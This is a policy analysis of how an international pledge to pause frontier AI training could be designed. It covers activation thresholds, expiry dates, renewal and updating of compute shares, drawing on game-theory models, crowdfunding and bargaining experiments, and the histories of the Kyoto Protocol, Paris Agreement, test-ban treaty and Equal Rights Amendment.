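A minimum participation rule can make leaving an agreement worse than staying in it. If there are ten countries and all join, each gets 50 points. Without a rule, a country that left would get 81.5. If the agreement requires all ten, it collapses when one leaves, every country goes back to acting alone, and the one that left gets 9.5. Almost all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), although little is known about how well such rules work.

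Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries would bind themselves to a minimum number of signatories. They modelled treaty-making as a three-stage game in which countries set the minimum, decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. In equilibrium some countries sign and others stay out, and the minimum keeps the signatories together. In an earlier working paper (2003), they used the model to explain why countries often support a minimum even if they do not intend to sign. In the ten-country example, a minimum of nine gives each of the nine members 41.5 points and the country left outside 81.5, so a country that expects to be the outsider will vote for nine.

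Negotiators should be wary of a state that proposes a threshold just low enough for the others to meet without it, because it may plan to benefit from the pause without joining. A higher threshold makes this harder, but it also lets more states block the pause by refusing to join, and any of them may hold out for a concession.

### How an agreement's duration affects who joins

Barrett's pessimistic result depends partly on what the remaining members do after a country refuses to join. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) studied countries that negotiate emission limits and the length of their agreement but each decide for themselves how much to invest in green technology. A country that has built many wind farms can expect its partners to demand deeper cuts from it next time, so countries invest little when a new negotiation is near.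 Economists call this a hold-up problem.

In their model, this problem can make countries more willing to join. Suppose a country that everyone expected to join stays out. The others think it will join next time, so they sign a short agreement rather than commit to a smaller group for many years. Because the agreement is short, its members invest little in green technology, and the resulting pollution also harms the country that stayed out. Staying out therefore harms a country more than it does in Barrett's model.

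The number of countries that can sustain an agreement depends strongly on their patience. When the cost of investing in technology and the cost of using less energy rise at the same rate, the formulas in Harstad's notes give a maximum of 5 members if countries value the next period half as much as the present one, and 21 if they value it 90 percent as much. If the agreement's duration is fixed in advance, the maximum falls to 3. Harstad advises letting the final members negotiate the duration, and not announcing it before countries have committed to joining.

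In a pause agreement, this advice would apply to the length of the pause, not to the pledge's expiry date. But the theory may not fit AI well. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) found that large coalitions are no longer feasible if countries can buy a cheap clean technology that is quickly ready for use, because the hold-up problem then hardly matters. A more basic difference is that the obvious investment for a state before a new round of talks is more chips, which would strengthen its position, so a short pause could lead to too much investment instead of too little. The extra investment might also punish a state that stayed out, but it would make the next pause harder to agree on.

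### Paying those who sign early

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) proposed paying contributors a bonus if the group misses its target. A suitable bonus makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do. If it attracts enough contributors, the group meets its target and no bonus is owed.

Adding the same idea to the model above means giving early signatories a bonus if no pause follows. The state that was far from the threshold and hoped for a concession of 5 points got 2.6 from signing and 3.9 from waiting. If it signed, it would have a 65 percent chance of collecting the bonus, so a bonus of 2 points would make signing worth as much as waiting.

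Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested such bonuses on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 dollars. Students could pledge as often as they liked but could not withdraw a pledge, and they saw every pledge as it was made. If the group fell short, everyone got their money back. In some groups, students also received a 20 percent bonus when this happened, either on all their pledges or only on those from the first minute.

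| Bonus after a failed campaign | Campaigns funded | Average raised by half-time | Median time until one person could complete it | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 164 | 88 seconds | 0 |
| 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 165 | 110 seconds | 21.4 |
| 20% on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 234 | 58 seconds | 12.8 |

Both bonuses clearly raised the success rate. The difference between the two success rates, 60.5 and 67 percent, was not statistically significant, but the early bonus cost 40 percent less. The bonus on all pledges also encouraged people to delay, and many of those campaigns depended on a rush of pledges in the last few seconds.

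The fourth column of the table shows when a single student could first gain by paying the whole remaining amount. Cason and colleagues point out that from then on, the students no longer needed to coordinate and were playing a waiting game over who would pay. Campaigns were about 8 percent more likely to succeed for every ten seconds sooner they reached this point.

The success rate fell as students gained experience, partly because they learned to hold back until the end. That is a bad sign for diplomacy, since governments are practiced at negotiating with each other. The size of the bonus probably matters too. Only 49 percent of campaigns with an early bonus of 10 percent succeeded.

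For a pause, the bonus could be money held by a third party, or guaranteed access to chips. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) shows that bonuses can also signal a project's quality. A promoter who expects a project to fail has little reason to promise payments if it does, so a government that funded a bonus would show some confidence in the pledge. However, a state that felt sure its rivals would refuse might sign only to collect the bonus, though it would have to pause if it was wrong.

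### Agreement at the last minute

People often settle just before a deadline even when they could have settled much earlier. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 percent on the day itself. Labour agreements also tend to come just before the old contract expires.

Their own experiment tested whether a deadline changes who gets the better deal. One player offered another a share of 25 tokens, each worth five cents. If the second player rejected the offer, the first had to raise it or end the game with nothing for either player. Without a deadline, a purely selfish second player should keep rejecting offers and end up with 24 tokens. With a deadline, the first player can wait until the last second, when there is no time left to bargain, and offer a single token.

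The second player accepted less with a deadline, as the theory predicts, but the drop was much smaller than the theory implies. The average accepted was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. Deadlines also seem to have made pairs more likely to end with nothing, which happened in 13 percent of games without a deadline, 20 percent with three minutes and 22 percent with one minute.

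In another version, the first player could turn to a second partner if talks with the first failed. With a three-minute deadline, the average accepted offer then fell to 8.5 tokens. This suggests that a pause coalition needing one more signature would have to concede less if several states could provide it. If only one state can, it may wait until the pledges are about to lapse and then demand large concessions, when the others have no time to look for an alternative.

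### Kyoto, where one withdrawal gave Russia a veto

Russia was in this position with the Kyoto Protocol, which needed ratification by industrialised states that together produced at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 emissions. The Sun Journal reported that the United States had produced 36 percent and Russia 17 percent. At first neither could block the treaty alone, because the other states had 64 percent without the United States and 83 percent without Russia. Without both, the rest had only 47 percent, so Russia could block the treaty once the United States was out.

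George W. Bush withdrew American support for the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Egenhofer (2003) wrote in *How EU can give Russia a nudge on Kyoto* that negotiators had chosen the 55 percent condition to avoid giving the United States a de facto veto. The American withdrawal left Russia with the deciding vote. The condition on the number of countries had long been met and put no pressure on Moscow.

The American withdrawal gave Russia two reasons to wait. Russia could ask for more in return for signing, and the treaty had become less valuable to it. Russia had a large surplus of emission allowances to sell, and *Russia and Japan* (2006) notes that the United States would have been the most important buyer. In the model above, *B* rose while the value of the agreement fell.

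Other governments offered Russia concessions. The European Union hinted at visa-free travel for Russians and support for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, according to Physics Today's *Russia to ratify climate protocol*. Bellona, an environmental group, reported that European countries made significant concessions in trade talks to win ratification, but that Putin still did not promise it. Henry and Sundstrom conclude that he delayed partly to obtain concessions and partly to get clearer evidence on what Russia stood to gain or lose. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a statistical study of the negotiations, found that European countries also offered selective incentives, such as EU membership, to most of the participants.

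Russia ratified in November 2004 and raised the emissions share to 61.6 percent, according to Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. The protocol took effect three months later, more than seven years after its adoption.

Russia owed part of its influence over the Kyoto Protocol to the choice of 1990 as the base year. Its emissions then fell sharply, largely because industrial output collapsed after 1991 (The Moscow Times, 2011), but its share under the treaty stayed at 17 percent. An activation clause with frozen compute shares could likewise give a veto to a state whose real share has since fallen.

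### Paris, where nobody had to wait for Russia

The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after governments adopted it on 12 December 2015. Entry into force required at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of world greenhouse gas emissions. The United States and China, with about 38 percent between them, joined on the same day in September 2016. Both thresholds were met after India and the European Union followed within about a month.

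No single state could have blocked the Paris Agreement from entering into force. Even without both the United States and China, the remaining countries had about 62 percent of emissions, enough to meet the threshold. Russia stayed out for years before joining in October 2019, and BusinessGreen's *Russia reviews ratification of Paris Agreement* still described it as a hold-out when Moscow began to reconsider. Russia had long delayed the Kyoto Protocol, but it had no veto over Paris that it could trade for concessions.

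The threshold was not the only reason states joined the Paris Agreement early. Each country sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it, so joining requires little. Many governments also wanted the agreement in force before the American presidential election in November 2016. A pause would require far more of its members, who could not set their own training limits.

### How far this evidence applies to rival states

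The findings on timing are the most likely to apply to a pause. Trade unions and companies often reach agreement late, as do parties to lawsuits, and they all have much more at stake than students in a laboratory. Russia's delay in ratifying the Kyoto Protocol shows that a government can also use a pivotal position to ask for concessions, though this is only one case and Russia had other reasons to delay.

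The bonus experiment is a much weaker guide to what a bonus would achieve among states. Students earned about $26 each, including a $5 participation fee. Every project was worth more to the group than it cost, and nobody could break a pledge. A government may doubt that a pause is worthwhile, and it has to consider that others may cheat. The experiment does suggest that a bonus should reward only early signatures, since one available until the deadline gives states no reason to hurry.

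Signing a pause agreement would probably be harder than signing a climate treaty. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, observe that most environmental agreements lack effective monitoring or enforcement. Governments can join them without giving up much. Rivals would trust a pause only if it included inspections, and those would make governments bear the burdens of signing sooner.

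Rivalry also means that a pause can leave its members worse off than if they had never paused, because a rival that ignores it may pull ahead. Cuts under a climate treaty, by contrast, still reduce total emissions if one country ignores it. Because of this risk, the United States and China would each probably insist on the other's signature, and a clause naming both would make that a condition of the agreement. Neither could then benefit from a pause without joining it, but each would have the kind of veto that Russia had over Kyoto.

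Using concessions to secure a missing signature would also be harder than it was for the Kyoto Protocol. The European Union could offer Russia easier trade and travel without weakening the protocol. An obvious concession from Washington to Beijing would be looser export controls on AI chips, but that would give China more computing capacity for training if the pause failed and change the compute shares that decide whether the pause begins.

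## Setting an expiry date for pledges that never take effect

A government that signs a pause pledge cannot know when or whether enough others will join. A later expiry date gives other states more time to sign, but if the pause then begins late, its terms will have been written for conditions that have since changed.

### The chance of activation and the growth of compute

Suppose a pledge has a steady 20 percent yearly rate of activation. The chance that it takes effect within *T* years is then

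> 1 − *e*^(−0.2*T*)

where *e* is about 2.718. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by a factor of 2.5ᵀ over the same period. The last column of the table assumes that the largest cluster has 100,000 H100-equivalents at signing and grows as fast as compute in general.

| Expiry after | Chance of activation | Growth in compute | Time the largest cluster needs for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
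| At signing | – | – | 2.9 days |
| 2 years | 33% | 6-fold | 11 hours |
| 5 years | 63% | 98-fold | 43 minutes |
| 10 years | 86% | 9,500-fold | 26 seconds |

Extending the term from five years to ten raises the chance of success by 23 percentage points, but compute would grow another 98-fold in that time if growth didn't slow. It probably will slow long before the ten years are up, if only for lack of electricity. But even after five years, a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would forbid runs that the largest cluster could finish within an hour, which is probably much stricter than the signatories intended.

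The 20 percent rate is invented, and no government has made a pledge from which anyone could estimate a real one. That uncertainty is a reason for a shorter term. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the rate is 40 percent and a 50 percent chance that the missing states will never sign. The average rate is still 20 percent, but the chance of activation is now 28 percent in two years, 43 percent in five and 49 percent in ten, so the second five years add only 6 points. If the pledge has not taken effect after five years, the chance that the missing states were ever going to sign falls to 12 percent.

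A drafter can also choose a date without estimating any rate, by asking each government how late it would still want a pause on these terms. If most would rather renegotiate after three years, a pledge that takes effect in the fourth year will start with a dispute.

### The test-ban treaty, thirty years without a date

States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1996, and it is still not in force. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, it takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026. Tonga is not one of the 44, however, and nine of those states have still not ratified.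 The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

The ninth state is Russia, which had ratified, but its parliament voted unanimously in October 2023 to withdraw the ratification. The parliament's chairman complained that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Waiting changed the coalition, since the long American delay gave Russia an argument for leaving.

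The delay also prevents states from using the treaty's inspection rules. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but both were far too weak for it to identify the cause. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, pointed out that the treaty has mechanisms for such disputes but that states can use them only after it enters into force.

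Still, an expiry date might have done the test-ban treaty more harm than good. Although the treaty has never taken effect, it has produced a network of about 300 certified monitoring facilities, and most signatories behave as if the ban applied. Signing a ban on nuclear explosions also commits a state to the same thing in 2026 as it did in 1996. A pause pledge with a fixed training limit and a list of compute shares would go out of date sooner.

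The list of states that had to ratify the treaty did more to block it than the lack of an expiry date. Diplomats met in September 2025 for the fourteenth conference on bringing it into force, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025). Such a conference can only encourage ratification, not shorten the list. A pause pledge that names the United States and China likewise needs an expiry date more than a pledge with only a percentage does, because no number of other signatures can make up for a refusal by either country.

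### The Doha Amendment, in force for one day of its period

The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 2012, set new emission targets for 2013 to 2020. It would take effect on the ninetieth day after three-quarters of the protocol's parties had accepted it, which the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat, put at 144 parties. Nigeria became the 144th on 2 October 2020, with hours to spare, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The amendment therefore took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

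Five countries accepted the amendment between 17 September and 2 October, according to dates published by IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. This fits the deadline effect seen in lawsuits and labour disputes. The deadline worked, but the amendment came too late to be of much use. The delay did less damage than a delay to a pause would, because the European Union and others had pursued their targets without waiting for the amendment. A state that fears its rivals will not pause until the agreement takes effect.

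The amendment's commitments had a fixed end date but no fixed start date. A pause agreement that expired on 31 December 2030 regardless of when it began would have the same flaw. If the threshold were reached in November 2030, the pause would last only a few weeks. Drafters can avoid this by having the pause run for a set period from the date it takes effect.

They also have to say whether the expiry date applies to the last signature or to the start of the pause. If the signatories to the sample activation clause reached 75 percent on the final day, 31 December 2029, the pause would start on 30 January 2030. If the clause instead required the pause to begin by the expiry date, the last useful day for signing would be 1 December, which a government could easily overlook.

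### The Equal Rights Amendment and its disputed deadline

Americans have argued for decades about a deadline of this kind. An amendment to the US Constitution needs ratification by three-quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50. In 1972, Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would guarantee equality of rights regardless of sex, and gave the states seven years to ratify it. *Lawsuits argue Equal Rights Amendment is valid constitutional amendment* (Bomboy, 2026) recounts that 35 states did so in that time. Congress extended the deadline to 1982, but no more states ratified by then. Nevada, Illinois and Virginia ratified between 2017 and 2020, which brought the total to 38, but five of the earlier states had voted to rescind their ratifications.

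Supporters say the Equal Rights Amendment is now part of the Constitution, partly because of where Congress put the deadline. Congressional Research Service's *The Equal Rights Amendment* explains that the deadline is in the clause proposing the amendment, not in the text that the states ratified. In the National Archives' *Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment Ratification Process*, officials replied that the deadline is valid and that the Archivist, who publishes new amendments, cannot legally publish this one. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 2025 that the states had missed the deadline. Equal Means Equal, a campaign group that brought its own lawsuit, reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts rejected its argument about the deadline in April 2026. Murphy (2026) took that case to another appeals court in August, in *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants Equal Means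 Equal/Heroica Foundation, and Jacqueline Fenore*.

The deadline has held up in court so far, but people are still litigating over it 44 years after it passed. Most of the dispute arises because the amendment's text contains no deadline and no rules on who may extend one or whether a state may take back its ratification. The courts have not yet settled the effect of the five rescissions. A pause pledge should include its deadline and the rules for extending it and for withdrawing in the text that governments sign, because there may be no court that both Washington and Beijing would accept.

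The 27th Amendment, which delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election, had no ratification deadline. Congress proposed it in 1789, and it reached the required number of states in 1992, counting some ratifications that were two centuries old. Zonta USA (2026), a women's advocacy group, quotes the Archivist who published it as saying that members of Congress put a lot of pressure on him, but that he considered publication a bureaucratic matter.

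In *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921), the Supreme Court reasoned that ratifications should come close enough together to reflect a common view at about the same time. Long gaps between ratifications hardly matter for a rule about congressional pay, but the Court's argument applies with more force to a pause, because each government promises to stop only on the understanding that the others also want to stop. A signature from 2027 is weak evidence of what its government wants in 2037.

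### What signatories may do while they wait

If the pledge is a treaty, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Kritsiotis's *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose* quotes in full, restricts its signatories a little even before it takes effect. A state that has only signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty unless entry into force is "unduly delayed".

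The time limit goes back to the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Commission explained that the duty needed some limit because treaties sometimes take a very long time to come into force, or never do.

Oddly, the limit protects only states that have ratified. A country that ratified the test-ban treaty in the 1990s could argue that a delay of almost thirty years is undue and that the duty has lapsed. The United States and China, which have only signed, cannot use that argument and could end their duty only by declaring that they will not join. A UN resolution from October 2025, also in the James Martin Center's collection, still urged all states not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but added that such restraint does not have the permanent and binding effect of entry into force.

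It is hard to say which acts would defeat the purpose of a pause that has not started. Ordinary training is presumably allowed, since the pledge forbids it only after activation. A state that rushed to complete a very large training run in the last weeks before activation might defeat that purpose, particularly if the pause was meant to prevent that kind of model. The Convention does not define "object and purpose". The United States has never ratified the Convention, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

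A drafter should therefore write the interim duty into the pledge, for example by requiring signatories to notify each other before any run above a certain size. Such a clause is even more important in a political declaration, because Article 18 does not cover it.

### One date for all or a term for each signatory

If every pledge lapses on the same day, signatures accumulate until then and everyone can see how much time is left. The disadvantage is that a late signatory gives up very little. The first government to join may keep its offer open for three years, while one that joins in the last month keeps it open for a month at most.

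Pledge terms that start at each government's signature treat governments equally, but they can break up a coalition just before it succeeds. Suppose the threshold is 85 percent of compute, each pledge lasts three years, and compute shares stay the same. The United States, with 72 percent, signs in January 2027. Allies with 8 percent sign in January 2029, and other states with 6 percent sign in February 2030. Together they hold 86 percent, but the American pledge lapsed a month earlier, so only 14 percent counts toward the threshold. If all the pledges had expired at the end of 2030, the pause would have begun.

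Separate terms also discourage early signatures, because a government that signs long before the others uses up its term while the pledge cannot take effect. Each time a large signatory's term ends, it can ask for something in return for signing again. A common date is better for a threshold based on compute, where one or two states hold most of the total. To make late signing less attractive, the clause could require anyone who signs in the final year to accept one extension in advance.

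### Lapse or renewal by default

The expiry clause determines who has to act when the date arrives. If the pledge lapses by default, every government that wants to keep it must renew in time, perhaps with a vote in its parliament. Suppose a coalition needs all five of its members, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing to renew on time because of an election or a crowded calendar. Even if all five still support the pledge, the chance that they all renew on time is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

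Renewal by default avoids this, since a government that does nothing stays in. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was similarly set to continue after a minimum of about 14 years, until two years after any party gave notice. Japan gave notice at the first opportunity. But automatic renewal can also lead governments to keep a pledge out of habit, without reconsidering its training limit or threshold.

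New START, a US-Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, lay between the two. It had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The US and Russia extended it shortly before the original term ended, and it has since lapsed.

A single extension suits a pause pledge, because compute changes too quickly for a long series of renewals on the same terms. Each signatory can decide whether to extend its own pledge, without a unanimous vote, and the number of pledges falls if some do not. This would be a bad rule for a pause already in force, where one departure may endanger everyone else, but it is acceptable before the pledge takes effect because nobody has stopped training yet.

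### A fixed date or an event

The clause could also tie expiry to an event. A pledge might lapse when a named state formally refuses to sign, when outsiders' compute passes a certain level, or when AI systems can do most AI research on their own. An event can match the reason for giving up more closely than a date can. But states may argue over whether the event has happened, and some may be able to cause it. For example, if the pledge lapses once outsiders hold 20 million H100-equivalents, outsiders can cancel it by buying enough chips.

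*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the related question of how an agreement that already restricts training should end. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used in training. It rates possible exit conditions on accuracy (how well a condition captures whether the risks have been dealt with), verifiability, preservation of sovereignty and precedent. A fixed time limit rates high on verifiability and precedent, medium on sovereignty and low on accuracy. Withdrawal after "extraordinary events", which several arms treaties allow, rates high only on sovereignty. Progress in preparedness, including safety research, rates high on accuracy but has little precedent. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which include START, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol, lists specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

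Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. If extraordinary events occur, a party could leave earlier by giving four months' notice.

The five years measure a pause that is already in force, so a drafter should not copy them into the expiry clause of a dormant pledge. Finke's arguments against fixed limits apply only partly to such a pledge. Finke argues that developers who expect no renewal will spend the final period preparing to scale up, but a dormant pledge does not restrict them, so its expiry would not free them to do so. The argument that a known end date gives interest groups a moment to concentrate their lobbying applies equally to a pledge awaiting renewal. Inaccurate timing also matters less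 for a dormant pledge. If an active pause ends too early, dangerous training may resume, whereas a dormant pledge that lapses too early can be signed again, though that would take time.

The notice period carries over better. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a frontier training run and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest such build so far took around four months, so a signatory that can leave within four months can respond before the outsider is ready. Four months is fairly short notice for a treaty. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites, about 72 percent required longer.

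A fixed expiry date works best for a pledge that has not taken effect, with perhaps one or two easily observed events that end it sooner. A named state's formal refusal to join is a good candidate, because a diplomatic note can confirm it and keeping the other states committed afterwards would achieve little.

### Whether signatures carry over to a new text

Governments that still want a pause after the expiry date will probably try again with new figures. A signature applies only to the text that was signed, so the count for the new text starts at zero unless the pledge provides otherwise. Collecting signatures again can be slow. The Doha Amendment needed 144 acceptances from countries that had already joined the Kyoto Protocol, and collecting them took almost eight years.

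Suppose an agreement expires because its signatories hold 80 percent of world compute and the threshold is 85 percent. If their signatures carry over to a new agreement, only another 5 percent of world compute is needed to reach the threshold. If the signatures lapse, each signatory can again hold out for better terms. This slows the second attempt but makes the first agreement less risky to join, because a government that signs early knows when it will regain its bargaining power.

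Transferring every signature to a new text would be hard to defend to a parliament that had approved a different one. A narrower rule could transfer a signature if the new text changes only the dates and the table of compute shares and the signatory does not object within 90 days. Any change to the training limit or the length of the pause would require a new signature, because those terms determine what a government has promised to give up.

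### How the term affects a state's reason to sign

The model of signing now or waiting covered a single year, but it can also show how the length of the term matters. This example assumes that the state far from the threshold is offered no concessions and that its figures stay the same each year until the pledge lapses. The coalition then has a 35 percent chance of forming each year if the state has signed and a 30 percent chance if it has not.

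| Term of the pledge | Value of signing now | Value of waiting | Advantage of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.60 | 2.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 years | 3.84 | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| 3 years | 4.34 | 4.25 | 0.09 |
| 4 years | 4.48 | 4.45 | 0.03 |
| 5 years | 4.44 | 4.45 | −0.01 |

A three-year term provides almost all the value of a longer one and still gives this state some reason to sign at once. A longer term makes the coalition more likely to form without the state's early help, and the state bears the burden of having signed for more years. The fifth year adds no value in this version because a pause that began then would end immediately. If the pause instead lasted five years from its start date and was always worth 10 points, the advantage of signing would peak at a two-year term and nearly disappear at five years. The differences are small in either case, and a modest concession to late signatories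 would outweigh them.

For a pivotal state, the chance of renewal matters more than the length of the term. Suppose the pledge is about to expire, and let *r* be the probability that the others are still committed a year later. If the state expects a 5-point concession for holding out, waiting is worth 13*r* and signing now is worth 10, so it should wait only if *r* is above 77 percent.

| Type of term | Assumed *r* | Value of waiting | Better choice |
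|---|---|---|---|
| Short, each signatory must sign again | 50% | 6.5 | Sign |
| Short, renews unless a signatory objects | 90% | 11.7 | Wait |
| Long, with several years left | 95% | 12.4 | Wait |

A short term that renews automatically thus gives a pivotal state almost as much reason to wait as a long one. A right to withdraw weakens that reason, even in a long pledge. If signatories can leave on four months' notice, a state that holds out cannot be sure the coalition will still exist next year.

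### States that run out the clock

One objection is that an expiry date helps states that want the pledge to fail. They only have to stall until the date, and the signatures collected over several years lapse. Opponents of the Equal Rights Amendment won this way. They only had to keep 13 of the 50 US states from ratifying before the deadline.

The objection is partly right. If a pledge activates at a rate of 20 percent a year, it will eventually take effect if it has no expiry date, but a five-year pledge has a 37 percent chance of expiring first. Renewal recovers most of the loss. If there is an 80 percent chance that the signatories renew after five years, the pledge has an 82 percent chance of taking effect within ten years, compared with 86 percent for a single ten-year term. Renewal also lets the signatories correct the training limit.

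An expiry date gives a state with a veto less extra power than it seems to, because that state can block the pledge anyway. The nine states whose ratifications are missing have held up the test-ban treaty, which has no expiry date, for three decades. When a pledge expires, the other governments stop waiting and can negotiate a text that does not depend on the state that refused.

It is harder to prevent stalling by a state that wants a pause but is holding out for better terms. The table suggests that such a state will sign if it believes the others may not renew the pledge after it lapses. But the others will still want a pause the day after it lapses and will be tempted to renew, so a promise never to do so is not very believable. Signatories can make the promise more believable by requiring a new parliamentary vote for any extension, which puts the outcome partly beyond their governments'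 control. This also raises the risk that a coalition everyone wants falls apart by accident.

### A sample expiry clause

The following clause could replace the last sentence of the sample activation clause. Its figures are again placeholders.

> This pledge lapses at the end of **31 December 2029** (UTC) unless the signatories have met the activation condition by then. Before that date, each signatory may extend its own pledge once, until **31 December 2031**. Until the signatories meet the condition, any of them may withdraw on **four months'** written notice. While this pledge is pending, each signatory shall notify the others before starting a training run above **10²⁷ FLOP**.

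A state that has given notice of withdrawal still counts toward the threshold for four months, and if the others reach the threshold in that time, it has to pause with them. Otherwise a signatory could leave just as its promise was about to take effect. Signatures do not carry over to a later text, because the clause does not mention one. A drafter who wants signatures to carry over needs to add the 90-day rule before anyone signs.

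## Updating each state's compute share on a schedule

The sample activation clause freezes compute shares at the end of 2026. A drafter who prefers current shares has to replace the frozen Annex with a procedure that specifies what to count, how often to count it and when new figures take effect.

The procedure also has to cover governments that have already signed. If the agreement includes the formula, a government accepts it by signing, and new figures can change how much its signature counts without another vote in its parliament. A government that dislikes the new figures can still use the four-month right of withdrawal in the sample expiry clause.

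### Stock, recent purchases or an average

The installed stock of chips is the natural thing to count, because a pause stops training on old chips as well as new ones. Purchases over the past year are easier to count, since sales and customs records cover them and nobody has to find out which old chips have failed. But purchases vary much more from year to year. A drafter could instead average each state's share of the stock over several years to smooth out changes.

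The table shows the compute share of a state that starts with 10 percent of the world's compute. A relaxed export rule lets it take 25 percent of new chips in the first year, after which it takes 10 percent again. The world's stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year.

| End of year | Share of stock | Share of that year's purchases | Three-year average of stock shares |
|---|---|---|---|
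| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 19.2% | 25% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 10% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 10% | 11.8% |

The average peaks in the third year, when the state's real share is almost back to normal. Averaging works well for quantities that fluctuate around a stable level, but the stock of chips is growing so fast that most of those in use today did not exist two years ago. Averaging capacity instead of percentages would give the latest year 65 percent of the weight, so the result would be close to the plain stock.

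The United States has 72 percent of the compute stock but made 78 percent of purchases in early 2026. It could therefore meet a 75 percent threshold alone today if the clause counted purchases, but not if it counted the stock. The stock is the better measure for a pause because it shows how much capacity the pause would cover.

The clause also has to define the unit of compute and assign every chip to a state. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their highest 8-bit speed, and warns that real performance depends on the task. Its ownership data cover chips from five makers and group them by company, so a treaty body would still have to decide which country's share includes a company's foreign data centres. Each of these choices can move a share by several percentage points. Settling them before anyone signs prevents later disputes and leaves less room for deliberate misreporting.

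### How often to count

Accurate figures take time to compile. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its analysis of the largest owners because the data were not yet final. If a treaty body counts chips every 31 December and publishes the result the following 30 April, the figures are four months old when they take effect and sixteen months old when the next ones replace them.

If compute is counted once a year and the results are published four months later, each official share is 16 months old by the time it is replaced, which is a long time for a state whose share is changing. If the United States has 72 percent at the count and keeps taking 78 percent of new compute, its real share is 73.6 percent on the day of publication and 76.3 percent a year later, 4.3 points above the official figure. Counting every six months would reduce the largest error only to 3.3 points, because the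 four-month delay remains.

Continuous updates would solve this if the estimates were precise, but each new estimate is another chance for an error to start the pause. If a coalition's true share is 74 percent, the threshold is 75 percent and estimates have a standard error of one percentage point, a single annual estimate has a 16 percent chance of wrongly showing 75 percent or more. The chance of at least one such error in a year rises to 50 percent with quarterly estimates and 87 percent with monthly ones. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice, every count would miss the same hidden chips, so extra estimates would add less risk but also less information.

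The treaty body could also recount compute shares only after certain events, such as a new signature or a change in export rules. This would keep the figures current when they matter most, but governments can influence the timing. A state could sign just after a large delivery of chips, and if any state could demand a recount, opponents of the pause would ask for one whenever the coalition looked weak. Allowing only a signature or a scheduled update near the threshold to trigger a recount is safer.

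The publication date also affects when states sign. In March, a government near the threshold may wait for the April figures, which could show that the others no longer need it or that it has become pivotal and can ask for more. An annual schedule at least limits this waiting to a few weeks a year.

### A coalition that crosses the threshold and falls back

At the end of 2027, a group of signatories holds 74 percent of world compute, and a state that has not signed holds 3 percent. During 2028, these states' compute grows by a factor of 2.4 and everyone else's by 2.8. The threshold is 75 percent, and the state with 3 percent signs on 1 July 2028.

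With continuous updates, the coalition has 75.6 percent on that day. The pause begins thirty days later, on 31 July, but in mid-September the coalition's share falls below 75 percent. With annual updates, the figures from the end of 2027 still apply, so the coalition counts as having 77 percent. Its official share drops to 74.2 percent when the new figures come out on 30 April 2029.

The sample clause does not say what happens then. If falling below the threshold ends the pause, the outcome depends entirely on the schedule:

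| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Continuous updates | The pause lasts from 31 July to mid-September 2028 |
| Annual updates | The pause lasts from 31 July 2028 to 30 April 2029 |
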